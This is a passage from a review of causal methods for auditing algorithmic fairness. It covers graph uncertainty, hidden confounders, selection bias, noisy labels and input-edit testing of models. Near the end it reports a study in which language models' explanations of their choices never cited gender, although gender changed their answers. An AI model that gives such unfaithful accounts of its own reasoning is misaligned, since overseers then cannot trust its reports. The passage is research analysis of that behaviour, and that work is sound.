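Ordinary confidence intervals are also unreliable when the analyst learns the graph first. According to *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* (2026), when an edge is weak, the probability of learning the wrong graph doesn't fall to zero as the data grow, and the interval then contains the true effect less often than its stated confidence level. The analyst also uses the same data to learn the graph and estimate the effect, so chance patterns that lead the algorithm to draw an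 edge can exaggerate the estimated effect along it.

One correction divides the error rate permitted for each interval, α, by the number of graphs the algorithm could have chosen. *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (2022) shows that the error rate after selection is then at most α. With four variables, there are 543 possible graphs, and a 95% interval becomes about twice as wide. With ten variables, there are 4.2 × 10¹⁸, and the interval becomes nearly five times as wide.

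Even that interval may not cover the effect the auditor cares about. *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery* (2024) points out that this line of work defines the effect by the selected graph. If the algorithm wrongly makes age a mediator, the interval covers the effect that gender would have if age really were one. The paper's method instead targets the true effect by resampling the discovery step. Other researchers have built valid intervals by inverting tests over many graphs.

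More data doesn't always narrow a confidence interval that reliably covers the true effect. Suppose the only evidence that experience affects ratings, and not the reverse, is a weak effect of age on experience. As that effect approaches zero, the two directions become impossible to tell apart. But experience has a substantial effect on ratings in one graph and none in the other. To be reliable however weak the age effect is, an interval has to include both the substantial effect and zero. *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* proves that in some cases like this, valid intervals can't shrink.

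### Auditing with many graphs at once

Valério and colleagues propose a six-step method in which auditors keep all the plausible graphs and report how much the verdict varies among them.

1. Write down constraints, for example that no other variable causes gender.
2. Draw a new sample from the training data, with replacement, and run a discovery algorithm on it. Repeat this many times.
3. List every graph in each equivalence class that results, and pool the graphs from all the runs.
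4. Calculate how much the graphs disagree.
5. For each graph, fit equations to the sample it came from, use them to compute a counterfactual for each test case, and run the classifier on the counterfactuals.
6. Calculate the switch rates for each graph, and report their mean and a 95% interval across the graphs.

Step 4 uses entropy. If an arrow e appears in a share p of the graphs, its entropy is

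H(e) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Dividing an arrow's entropy by ln 2 gives 0 if the arrow appears in every graph, 0.47 if it appears in 90% of them and 1 if it appears in half. Valério and colleagues average these values over all arrows that appear at least once. They also calculate the average for only the protected attribute and the variables downstream of it, since only those can change in a counterfactual.

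Valério and colleagues use BOSS for the discovery step. It searches over orderings of the variables for the graph with the best score. According to the manual of Tetrad, the software that implements it, BOSS doesn't model hidden variables, and its performance depends on the score and on the strength of the penalty. They kept the score and penalty strength fixed, so their intervals don't include the uncertainty from those choices.

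### How a wrong constraint can produce a confident answer

The first test of the method used 1,000 simulated cases with a binary protected attribute A and two continuous features, X₁ and X₂. The classifiers received only X₁ and X₂. The table gives the logistic regression results, with 100 resamples per row. The last column is the positive switch rate for cases with A = 0.

| Constraint | Entropy, all arrows | Entropy, downstream of A | Positive switch rate (95% interval) |
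|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.61 | 20.5% (0 to 60.0%) |
| A comes first | 0.37 | 0.37 | 57.9% (50.0 to 66.7%) |
| A, then X₁, then X₂ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 57.6% (50.0 to 62.6%) |
| No arrow A → X₂ | 0.83 | 0.90 | 18.4% (0 to 59.2%) |
| No arrow A → X₁ | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.4% (0 to 6.7%) |

Without constraints, the mean of 20.5% is misleading because it averages two very different results. The number of graphs and their entropies imply that 91 of the 100 runs found the chain A – X₁ – X₂ with both edges undirected, and the other nine connected every pair of variables. Together, the runs give 327 graphs. In 200 of them A affects nothing, so no decision can switch, while in most of the others the rate is close to 58%. The mean also depends on how the method counts graphs, because a run that yields six possible graphs gets twice the weight of a run that yields three.

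Specifying that A comes first is enough here to make every run include the arrow A → X₁. The switch rate then stays near 58% in all three classifiers that Valério and colleagues tried.

Forbidding A → X₁ without imposing an order gives the opposite verdict, with a narrow interval. The constraint is wrong because Valério and colleagues generated A as a coin toss, so neither feature can have caused it, and its association with X₁ must be an effect of A. The algorithm isn't given this information, so when it can't draw A → X₁, it draws X₁ → A, which fits the data equally well. By the same calculation, A affects nothing in 200 of the 209 graphs. Changing A therefore doesn't change the features, and the classifier appears almost perfectly fair.

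An auditor who is convinced that gender doesn't affect experience might easily forbid the arrow from gender to experience but forget to forbid the reverse one. The audit would then find no effect of gender through experience, and the narrow interval would make this result look firm.

### Results on Compas and Adult

Valério and colleagues kept the 6,150 Compas defendants who identified as African-American or Caucasian and trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without race as an input. They put race, age and sex in the first tier, forbade edges among those three, and ran BOSS on 100 resamples.

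| Classifier | White defendants predicted not to reoffend, reversed if Black | Black defendants predicted to reoffend, reversed if white |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7 to 42.3%) | 37.2% (36.7 to 37.3%) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8 to 28.8%) | 28.2% (28.2 to 28.2%) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5 to 29.1%) | 39.1% (37.4 to 41.7%) |

The classifiers never received race, and the constraints kept age and sex fixed, so these reversals must come from the remaining inputs, which are juvenile offences, adult offences and the severity of the charge. Unlike the three outcome studies, this one audits models' predictions, but the researchers trained these models themselves and did not audit the Compas tool.

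The intervals greatly understate the uncertainty about the result, since they account for disagreement among graphs but not for the limited number of test cases. If 300 white defendants in the test set had negative predictions, sampling error alone would give the 28.8% a margin of about five percentage points on either side. The equations are also uncertain. Valério and colleagues used linear ones, which can give a defendant with no prior offences a negative number of prior offences in the counterfactual.

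The ban on edges between race, age and sex also removes the edge whose direction reversed the indirect effect in the 2023 study. The ban is reasonable because it keeps a defendant's age the same when the auditor changes the defendant's race, but the narrow intervals depend partly on it. With the constraints, overall entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.26, but the entropy downstream of race rose from 0.26 to 0.33. The algorithm thus became less consistent about the effects of race, even though the switch rates varied less.

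For Adult, Valério and colleagues trained the same kinds of classifier without gender and used similar tiers, but only ten resamples. Without constraints, the evidence of discrimination was weak and very uncertain. With the tiers, more of the men predicted to have high incomes would have lost that prediction had they been women, and the intervals narrowed. The researchers conclude with high confidence that the classifiers are unfair to women, which is a strong conclusion from so few resamples.

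Adding the tiers raised entropy on Adult from 0.50 to 0.67 overall and from 0.65 to 0.76 downstream of gender. The researchers suggest that an auditor could treat a fall in entropy as evidence that the data support a constraint and a rise as evidence that they don't, but their own results undermine this. Entropy rose on Adult even though most of the tiers are beyond dispute, since neither occupation nor working hours can change a person's age or native country. In the simulation, the false ban on A → X₁ lowered entropy from 0.77 to 0.54 overall and from 0.61 to 0.26 downstream of A. Entropy measures how much the graphs disagree, and a false constraint can reduce disagreement by excluding the correct graphs.

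Grouping variables into clusters can reduce the number of contestable arrows. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) trains fair models using a partly known graph over clusters instead of single variables. For instance, an analyst who groups education with occupation needs to know how the group relates to gender and income, but not whether education affects occupation or the reverse. Clustering wouldn't have settled the dispute over age and sex in the Adult data, because an audit of sex has to separate sex from age.

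## Hidden causes, selected samples and faulty labels

Resampling the data and comparing algorithms can expose an unstable graph, but neither helps with a fault that affects every sample and every algorithm in the same way. Such a fault can arise when an unrecorded cause affects both a mediator and the prediction, when the records include only people someone has selected, or when the column the auditor treats as the truth contains errors.

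### A hidden cause in the Berkeley data

The usual reading of the Berkeley figures is that the gap between men's and women's admission rates came from their choice of department. The statistician William Kruskal objected that comparing men and women within departments is misleading if something unrecorded affects both the choice of department and the admission decision. His example was the applicant's state of residence. Sex and residence then both affect department, which makes it a collider, so men and women who apply to the same department may differ in where they live. If committees preferred Californians, and the women applying to each department were more often Californian than the men, equal admission rates would conceal a penalty for women.

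Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, work out what the figures can establish if such a cause may exist. They consider the difference that sex would make if everyone applied to the same department, d. For women compared with men, this effect lies between

P(admitted, d | woman) + P(rejected, d | man) − 1

and

1 − P(rejected, d | woman) − P(admitted, d | man).

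If a department attracts 10% of each sex and admits half of those applicants, the limits are as wide as −0.90 and 0.90 because nobody knows how many of the other 90% would have been admitted there.

The figures would rule out equal treatment only if the limits for some department excluded zero. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of plausible admission probabilities for the six largest departments. No set ruled out equal treatment, and they concluded that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable". But the limits for a department can exclude zero only if the percentage of male applicants who chose it plus the percentage of female applicants who chose it exceeds 100%. In these records the largest such sum is about 44%, so the test could not have detected discrimination, however severe.

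### Assuming a hidden cause of a given strength

Limits that allow for a hidden cause of any strength are usually too wide to be useful. Sensitivity analysis narrows them by assuming a particular strength and calculating how much the verdict could change. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) distinguishes two versions. The analyst either picks a strength and finds the range of possible effects, or finds how strong the hidden cause must be to explain away the whole effect.

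Suppose women average two years less experience than men, and that at equal experience a model scores women one point lower. Among applicants of the same sex, experience has a standard deviation of 4 years. Scores have a standard deviation of 8 points among applicants of the same sex and experience. Now suppose something unrecorded affects both experience and score, and let p be the correlation that it creates between the unexplained parts of the two. In a linear model, the direct effect of being a woman is

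−1 − 4 × p/√(1 − p²),

where 4 is the two-year gap multiplied by 8 points and divided by 4 years.

| Hidden correlation p | Direct effect of being a woman, in points |
|---|---|
| −0.50 | +1.3 |
| −0.24 | 0.0 |
| −0.10 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −1.0 |
| 0.10 | −1.4 |
| 0.50 | −3.3 |

A negative correlation could arise if recent graduates have less experience but newer skills, and the model rewards those skills. A woman with as much experience as a man is then more likely to have graduated long ago, which could explain her lower score.

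If the unexplained parts are Gaussian, every row of the table fits the records equally well, so more data won't help the auditor choose between them. Someone has to judge whether a correlation of −0.24 is plausible. One way to do this is to leave out a recorded variable on purpose and measure the correlation that results. If omitting the applicants' references creates a correlation of only 0.05, a hidden cause would have to be about five times as strong to remove the penalty.

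### Sensitivity analysis of fair predictors

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) use this approach to test predictors designed to be counterfactually fair. In their first experiment, they predict US law students' first-year grades from college grades and an admission test, with race as the protected attribute.

1. They assume no hidden causes and fit an equation for each of the two scores. Their predictor uses only the part of each score that the equations leave unexplained.
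2. They suppose that a hidden cause has correlated those two unexplained parts, and refit the equations with that correlation.
3. From the new equations, they compute the scores that each student would have had with a different race.
4. They run the original predictor on these scores and average the squared change in its predictions.

The change is zero when there is no hidden cause. It rose quickly as the correlation increased from zero to about 0.1, then slowly until about 0.9. The researchers suspect that a slight error in the form of their equations caused the early jump, in which case the hidden cause had little effect over most of the range. Their second experiment predicted the health of staff in the UK's National Health Service from three measures of satisfaction. With three variables, setting every hidden correlation to its maximum is not necessarily the worst case, so they searched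 for the worst combination. The results followed a similar pattern.

Kilbertus and colleagues also report that, at every strength they tried, their predictor was less unfair than two ordinary ones, one of which used race. But they measured unfairness differently for the ordinary predictors, as the average squared difference between their predictions and those of the fair predictor. By that measure, a predictor that gave every student the same grade would count as unfair, even though changing a student's race would never change its prediction.

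Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, bound the direct, indirect and spurious effects separately. The strength of the hidden cause is a number Γ of at least 1. Among people with the same recorded confounders, a hidden trait may be up to Γ times as common in one group as in the other. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. Schröder and colleagues also train a neural network to keep the worst value within each bound close to zero. They tested it on simulated data with a hidden cause, and these are the average bounds over five runs:

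| Network | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Constraint that assumes no hidden cause | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Constraint that allows for one | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

Most of the improvement in the indirect effect came from having any constraint. The last network did better on the direct effect, but the middle network's bounds had a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, so five runs are weak evidence of a difference. For US prisoners convicted of drug offences, the unconstrained network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the last network predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in those data, so this experiment can't confirm that the bounds are right.

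Bhadane and colleagues point out that the hidden causes in this method affect the protected attribute itself. That may suit race, which is associated with family background and birthplace, but it is less useful for gender, which has few causes. Kruskal's objection concerned a hidden cause of both the mediator and the outcome.

Some findings survive a sensitivity analysis. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports an analysis with a direct effect of sex, in which the lower bound of the researchers' causal measure stayed at or above 0.172 at every strength of confounding they tested. In a separate case with a compliance threshold of 0.05, the lower end of the 95% interval was still about 0.21 under the strongest confounding tested, which was 1.5 on their scale. They claim robustness only to modest confounding in that case. An auditor would need to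 know what 1.5 means in practice, because this scale differs from both Γ and p.

A narrow interval can also come from the graph. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* allows for hidden causes without fixing their strength, and examines the scores that the Compas tool actually gave. Men were 6.3 percentage points more likely than women to get a high score. The indirect effect of sex could be anywhere from −2.0 to 16.6 points and the spurious part from −12.8 to 15.2, so either could be positive or negative. For race, the gap was 25.4 points and the interval for the spurious part was only 23.5 to 27.7. But the researchers' graph had no path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects were set to zero and the whole gap was treated as spurious. They still consider the gap unfair, since an algorithm produced the scores and nobody has a full list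 of the variables behind it.

### How selection can hide a penalty

Auditors of hiring models often have records only for applicants who reached a certain stage. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each sex is highly skilled. The employer interviews all the men and all the skilled women, but only half of the other women. A model then gives each interviewee a score, which is the chance of a job offer. The score is 0.2, plus 0.6 for high skill, minus 0.1 for being a woman.

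| | Interviewed | Highly skilled | Score if highly skilled | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Women | 75 | 67% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The model subtracts 0.1 from every woman's score, but the stricter selection of women raises their average by 0.6 × (⅔ − ½) = 0.1, which exactly cancels the penalty. Men and women therefore get offers at the same rate, so PC's first round of tests deletes the edge between gender and offer. If the employer had interviewed everyone, women would have averaged 0.4, and PC would have kept the edge, given enough applicants.

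PC then wrongly identifies skill as a collider, as it did with experience in the earlier example of cancelling effects. GES and FCI make the same error, pointing both edges at skill, and more data only makes this result more stable. If the auditor forbids the arrow from offer to skill, FCI returns a graph in which skill and offer share a hidden cause. The model then appears to use neither skill nor gender.

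Comparing men and women of equal skill would reveal the penalty, since skilled men score 0.8 and skilled women 0.7. PC never makes this comparison once it has deleted the edge, but an auditor can make it separately, knowing that a job offer can't affect the skill an applicant already had. The comparison is reliable here only because the employer selected on gender and skill alone, and the records contain both. If the records didn't include skill, the auditor could compare only the average scores of men and women, which are equal.

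### Effects that cancel

The interview example violates faithfulness, the assumption that effects never happen to cancel. Even if exact cancellation is unlikely, a near-cancellation can be hard to detect. If the employer had interviewed 60% of the less skilled women instead of 50%, women would have averaged 0.475, but the auditor would have needed more than 6,000 interviewees of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. People may bring about a near-cancellation themselves, for example if women who expect a penalty apply only when they are unusually well qualified.

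Some cancellations hide an effect even when we compare people of equal skill. In a simplified version of an example by Bhadane and colleagues, an admissions committee tosses a coin for each applicant, then admits men on heads and women on tails. Every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex were different. Yet every department admits half of each sex, so no independence test can detect the arrow from sex to admission.

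### Why selection undermines counterfactuals

Selection also causes problems when the auditor already has a graph and wants to compute counterfactuals. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, examine the common assumptions that nothing causes the protected attribute and that the unexplained parts of all the variables are independent. Together, these imply that the men in the data, had they been women, would on average resemble the women in the data. Randomisation guarantees this similarity in a clinical trial. It is also plausible for sex at birth in a whole population, but often not in a selected sample.

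In the interview example, sex doesn't affect skill, so half of the interviewed men would still be highly skilled if they had been women. A model with the two standard assumptions would instead predict that two thirds of them would be highly skilled, the same share as among the interviewed women. It would give these men an average score of 0.5 as women, instead of the correct 0.4, and would therefore estimate a total effect of zero.

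Fawkes and colleagues give three ways to justify the standard assumptions for a dataset:

- The data cover the whole population.
- Selection is unrelated to the relevant characteristics, as in a random sample.
- Selection depends on them, but in a way that balances exactly, which would violate faithfulness.

They also derive a test that can refute the assumptions but can't confirm them. The test uses a ratio: the share of all women who are in the data, divided by the share of all men who are. If women with some set of characteristics have a chance of being in the data that is higher than this ratio, the assumptions are false. In the interview example, the ratio is 0.75 and skilled women have a chance of 1, so the assumptions are false there.

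The Adult data fail this test. The ratio is about 0.48, but the dataset includes everyone in the underlying census data who worked and met a few other conditions, such as earning more than $100 a year. Any woman who met these conditions was therefore certain to be included. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that the path-specific analysis of Adult in *Fair Inference On Outcomes* does not meet the conditions that would guarantee its results. The same concern applies to later estimates of the effects of sex in Adult by Binkytė and colleagues, Mahajan, and Valério and colleagues.

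They don't extend the argument to race, because they doubt that the assumptions hold even for a whole population. A child's race at birth is associated with the family's education, income and neighbourhood, so race isn't assigned as it would be in a randomised trial.

Better algorithms offer only limited help. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) notes that FCI can allow for both hidden causes and selection, but uses only conditional independences. Newer methods learn more about hidden variables from other features of the data, but researchers can't rely on them when selection is possible. Selection can affect experiments too. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) gives the example of mobile app tests, which include only people who already use the app, and warns that ignoring this selection leads to incorrect graphs.

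### When another model supplies the labels

An auditor may compare predictions for men and women who have the same true outcome. If the recorded outcome is wrong, this comparison can suggest an effect of gender that does not exist or hide a real one. In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Multiclass CNN Classifications Using Causal Modeling*, Byun, Hui and Lau (2025) trained a neural network to recognise emotions in FairFace, a collection of 97,698 photographs of faces. FairFace records race, gender and age but not emotion, so they used the emotions predicted by DeepFace, a separate pre-trained model, as the true labels.

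Their network agreed with DeepFace on 58.3% of 5,477 test photographs. They merged the rarer emotions into one class and used 4,381 of these photographs to estimate, for each emotion,

predicted probability = β₀ + β₁ × male + β₂ × label,

where "label" is 1 if DeepFace assigned that emotion and 0 otherwise. They interpret β₁ as gender bias. To correct it, they subtract β₁ from each man's probability and then choose the emotion with the highest probability. The last two columns below give the gap between men and women in how often the network recognised each labelled emotion, measured on the remaining 1,096 photographs.

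| Emotion | β₁ | Gap before correction | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | −0.058 | 12.8 points | 9.7 points |
| Neutral | +0.052 | 17.4 points | 10.5 points |
| Sad | +0.025 | 13.2 points | 4.5 points |
| Others | +0.026 | 11.7 points | 7.2 points |

Byun and colleagues write that the network was more likely to classify women as happy or sad, but their own counts contradict this for sadness. In either the 1,096 photographs or the 4,381, the network classified 16% of the men or slightly more as sad, and about 15% of the women. Among faces labelled sad, it classified a higher share of women than men as sad.

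It is also unclear whose bias β₁ measures. Imagine a labeller that calls a woman's face happy if her smile scores at least 5 out of 10, but requires at least 7 from a man. Smiles are evenly spread from 0 to 10 for both sexes. A network ignores gender and sets the probability of happiness to the smile score divided by 10. Its average predictions are:

| | Labelled happy | Not labelled happy |
|---|---|---|
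| Women | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Men | 0.85 | 0.35 |

At either label, men's probabilities are 0.10 higher than women's, so β₁ is +0.10 even though the network gives the same probability to men and women who smile equally. Subtracting 0.10 from every man's probability would therefore introduce a bias. If the network instead copied the labeller exactly, β₁ would be zero and the correction would leave the labeller's bias in place.

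The label in this example is a collider on the path gender → label ← smile → prediction. Holding the label fixed opens this path, since the regression doesn't include the smile. Kruskal's objection applies here too, with the label in place of the department and unrecorded facial features in place of residence.

In the actual study, β₁ for happiness was negative, but that doesn't prove the network was biased either. If women smile more broadly in these photographs, a yes-or-no label captures only part of the difference. Women with the same label as men would still have broader smiles on average, and a network that looked only at smiles would give them higher probabilities of happiness.

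Most of the difference in predicted happiness between women and men was already in the labels. DeepFace labelled 38% of the women and 23% of the men in the test photographs happy, while the network's adjusted predictions were 41% and 24%. The correction treats the 15-point gap in the labels as accurate. The gap may be accurate if women did look happier in these photographs, but confirming that would require a better measure of emotion.

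The correction's results are also less impressive than the narrower gaps suggest. Accuracy, which here still means agreement with DeepFace, rose from 60.4% to 60.8%, a gain of four photographs. The gap for sadness narrowed mainly because the network got worse at recognising it in women, from 42 of 86 faces to 33. For men, the number fell from 42 of 118 to 40. The published equations change only men's probabilities, so women's predictions shouldn't have changed. The software must have done something that the equations leave out.

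### Small faults in combination

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) extends sensitivity analysis to selected samples and faulty labels. The auditor supplies the protected attribute, the recorded outcome and the predictions, along with a graph of how the fault might arise and a limit on its size. Software then searches all the causal models consistent with these inputs for the highest and lowest values a fairness measure could take.

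A review of 14 benchmark datasets reported that 85% had selection bias and 69% recorded a stand-in for the outcome of interest. For example, a company that wants to predict how good an employee will be may have only performance reviews, which may themselves be biased. The third problem the review covered was policies outside the model that affect the outcome, such as a bank's interest rates, which influence whether borrowers repay. Every dataset had at least one of the three problems.

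Even small faults in the data can make a fairness measure uninformative. Fawkes and colleagues trained a classifier on Adult to satisfy equalised odds, then allowed for up to 5% wrong labels and 5% of the population missing. The upper bound on the difference in error rates reached the highest possible value. This is a worst case, not an estimate. It could arise because women with high incomes make up less than 4% of the Adult records, so if 5% of labels were wrong, they could include all of theirs.

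Demographic parity was the most robust measure tested because it doesn't use the recorded outcome. Its robustness doesn't justify relying on it in an audit, since parity holds exactly among the interviewees in the hiring example despite the penalty.

The bounds also depend on what the auditor assumes about the errors. In the Compas data, recorded reoffending stands in for actual reoffending. The auditor could assume that every recorded offence is genuine and some offences went undetected, or that every offence was detected and some records are false. Fawkes and colleagues find different bounds under the two assumptions and consider the first more realistic. They advise starting with few assumptions and then adding more, so the auditor can see which ones the result depends on.

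## Testing the finding by changing the model's inputs

In the interview example, stricter selection of women cancelled a penalty of 0.1, so comparing the average scores of men and women could not reveal it. An auditor who can run the model can find the penalty by changing the gender entry of any interviewed woman to "man", which raises her score by 0.1. Changing the skill entry moves the score by 0.6. The model therefore uses both gender and skill, although the graph that FCI returned implied that it used neither. These tests don't require labels or a full list of causes, because the auditor decides what to change and compares each applicant only with an edited copy of the same applicant.

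Researchers who study human employers can't do this. A manager who has judged an applicant as a woman can't judge the same applicant afresh as a man, so researchers see only one of the two results. *Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) notes that the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. An auditor can observe both results if the model always gives the same output for the same input. If its answers vary, as a language model's often do, the auditor can compare two sets of answers.

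Changing the model's inputs tests only part of a learned graph. It can confirm or refute the arrows into the prediction, such as experience → score, but not gender → experience, because editing the gender on a résumé doesn't change the applicant's experience.

### What each kind of edit measures

Suppose a screener starts every applicant at 40 points and adds 3 for each year of experience. It adds 4 if the gender field is "man" and subtracts 5 if the résumé names a women's college. Anna has six years of experience and went to a women's college, so she gets 53. Suppose also that if she had been a man, she would have had eight years of experience and gone to a mixed college.

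| What the auditor changes | Anna's new score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gender field | 57 | +4 |
| Gender field and college | 62 | +9 |
| Gender field, college and experience | 68 | +15 |

All three differences are correct, but they measure different things. The 4 points are the direct effect of the gender field, and the 15 are the total effect of gender on Anna's score. If the developer deleted the gender field, the test in the first row would have no field to change, but 11 of the 15 points would remain.

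The easiest test for a model that uses tabular data is to flip the recorded sensitive attribute, but this leaves proxies unchanged and can produce inputs that rarely occur in real data. For example, the Adult data have a column for household role, with values such as "husband" and "wife". Changing "female" to "male" while leaving "wife" in place creates a combination that almost never appeared in the training data, so the model's output may reveal little about how it treats real men. The output may also stay the same because the model infers gender from "wife".

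For text, the auditor can write two versions that differ in a name or a pronoun. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, 2026) instead labels people explicitly as male or female. It avoids names because they signal more than gender, and pronouns because the results can depend on occupational stereotypes and on how a model matches pronouns to people. Explicit labels isolate gender better, but few résumés contain them, so an auditor of a deployed screener may still need to test names.

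Changing one sign of gender at a time can miss an effect. For example, a résumé screener might subtract 10 points if it finds any sign that the applicant is a woman. If a résumé has two such signs, the name Anna and membership of a women's chess club, changing either one alone leaves the score the same, but changing both raises it by 10 points.

Images are harder to edit without changing more than the sensitive attribute. To make a woman's face look like a man's, software has to alter several features, and it may alter others that the auditor wanted to keep. If the software learned from photographs in which women smile more, it may also weaken her smile. A model that responds only to smiles would then seem to respond to gender. The crude recolouring of a hand that changed Google's label from "gun" to "monocular" has a similar weakness, since it could also have changed the image's contrast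 and texture.

The most ambitious design changes gender together with the features it affects, as Valério and colleagues did. Phenomenal World (2019) describes this approach as switching race at the top of a causal diagram and letting the effect pass along the paths to the outcome. Someone has to supply the new values of the affected features, as with Bob's income in the tax example. If Anna would have had only one more year of experience as a man, the total effect on her score is 12 points instead of 15, and querying the screener further can't show which figure is right.

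### Repeated runs, placebo edits and effect sizes

When a model's answers vary at random, a single pair of answers proves little. The auditor can repeat each comparison, test more applicants, or do both. With n applicants and r comparisons for each, the standard error of the average effect is

√(σₐ²/n + σᵣ²/(n × r)),

where σₐ is the standard deviation of the true effect across applicants and σᵣ is the random variation in one comparison. Suppose σₐ is 10 points, σᵣ is 20 points, and the auditor can afford 1,000 comparisons.

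| Applicants | Comparisons for each | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 points |

Testing many applicants once each is best for estimating the average effect. If a rejected applicant wants to know about her own case, repeating the test on her application is more useful, because 1,000 comparisons would estimate the effect on her score with a standard error of 0.6 points. In either case, the auditor should alternate between original and edited inputs. If all the originals ran on Monday and all the edited versions on Tuesday, an overnight model update could look like an effect of gender.

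A model may react to any change of wording, so repeating the test doesn't show that gender made the difference. A placebo edit checks for this by making a similar change that should not matter, such as replacing Anna with Julia. If changing Anna to Thomas reverses 8% of decisions and changing Anna to Julia reverses 6%, most of the 8% may have little to do with gender. The direction of the reversals also helps distinguish gender bias from sensitivity to wording, because sensitivity to wording should favor men about as often as women, while gender bias should mostly favor one of them.

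Placebo names also show how unreliable a comparison of just two names can be. If scores for different women's names have a standard deviation of 2 points, and men's names vary equally, the gap between one man's name and one woman's has a standard error of 2.8 points. Averaging over 20 names of each gender reduces the standard error to 0.6 points. For images, the auditor can measure the effect of the editing itself by having the software turn a woman's face into a man's and back again, then comparing the model's output for the result with its output for the original photograph.

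Besides a p-value, the report should give the average change in score and the share of decisions reversed in each direction, alongside the same figures for the placebo.

### Comparing a model's behaviour with its explanations

A language model's explanation of its own decision can be wrong, although asking for one is easier than testing the model with changed inputs. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. One was an intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The model chose the woman in 74 of 100 answers. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 of 100. Its explanations mentioned traits or skills in more than 80% of answers and age in about two thirds,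 but never gender.

The swap raised the older candidate's share by 44 points, from 26% to 70%, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way from random variation in the answers. That margin covers only this one question, which was written to provoke a misleading explanation, so the result doesn't show how often the same thing would happen in real hiring. The researchers also discarded answers in which the model declined to choose.

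For a broader test, they used 30 questions that draw on social stereotypes.

1. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as the people's genders or what they were doing.
2. It rewrote the question for each concept, either swapping the information between the two people or removing it.
3. The model under test answered every version 50 times.
4. Matton and colleagues compared each concept's effect on the answers with how often the explanations cited it.

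They measure the effect of an edit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P_new(y) × ln[P_new(y) / P_old(y)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, and they average this over the edits to a concept. Because each edit leaves the other concepts as they were, this is a direct effect. It is zero if the answers don't change, and for the nurse question it would be about 0.42. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whom a change favours. Random variation also pushes it above zero. With three possible answers, all fairly common, and 50 runs of each version, simple counting would give about 0.04 on average for an edit that did nothing. Matton and colleagues reduce this noise by fitting one statistical model to all the questions, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

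One question described a man and a woman who had stayed behind after a party. The man was talking softly, the woman was walking around the room, and the model had to choose who was "acting calm and reasonably". Gender had an effect of 0.07 on GPT-3.5's answers, 0.55 on GPT-4o's and 0.63 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. None of the three models' explanations cited gender.

The figure for Claude combines two behaviours. Claude chose the person talking softly in 26% of answers when that person was a man and 5% when the person was a woman, which suggests a bias against women. When the question didn't mention gender, Claude chose that person in 84% of answers. Mentioning gender made it much more likely to answer that there was not enough information, and Matton and colleagues attribute this kind of behaviour to safety training. If all of Claude's other answers were "not enough info", removing gender contributes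 nearly five times as much to the measured effect as swapping it. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore report the effect of swapping gender separately from the effect of removing it.

Matton and colleagues also give each model an overall score for how well its explanations match its behaviour, based on the correlation between effects and citations. GPT-3.5 scored highest, at 0.75, against 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o, though the intervals overlap widely. But a good score does not rule out a hidden effect of the protected attribute. GPT-3.5's explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's. On a question about a wheelchair user and a jogger, GPT-3.5 scored 0.84, even though physical ability had an effect of 0.13 that its explanations never cited.

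The edits can go wrong. In a question about who was trying to buy drugs, GPT-4o was supposed to change two people's races but also changed their genders. Matton and colleagues noticed and relabelled the concept "social identities", since the test could no longer separate race from gender. They had also asked GPT-4o to flag its incoherent edits, but it rarely did, and some of the edits it flagged were fine. Someone should read at least a sample of the edited inputs before trusting the results.

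### A benchmark of gender cues in value trade-offs

In 2026, Liu, Yu and Liu tested seven language models on dilemmas in which two people propose different decisions, each serving a different value. The dilemmas, written in Chinese, cover citizenship, work, family and education, and use 90 ordered pairs of values, such as security against self-direction. Each of the 3,600 dilemmas has five versions: no gender stated, two men, two women, and a man and a woman in either arrangement. The researchers presented the two proposals in both orders, because models can favour whichever comes first, for a total of 36,000 prompts.

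On average, swapping the genders of a man and a woman reversed 8.1% of decisions. Changing two men into two women reversed 5.0%. None of the five versions is a placebo, but this one comes close because it alters both labels without giving either proposal a gender advantage.

| Model | Two men become two women | A man and a woman swap | Share of swap reversals that favour the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
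| GPT-4o-mini | 5.4% | 7.4% | 84.9% |
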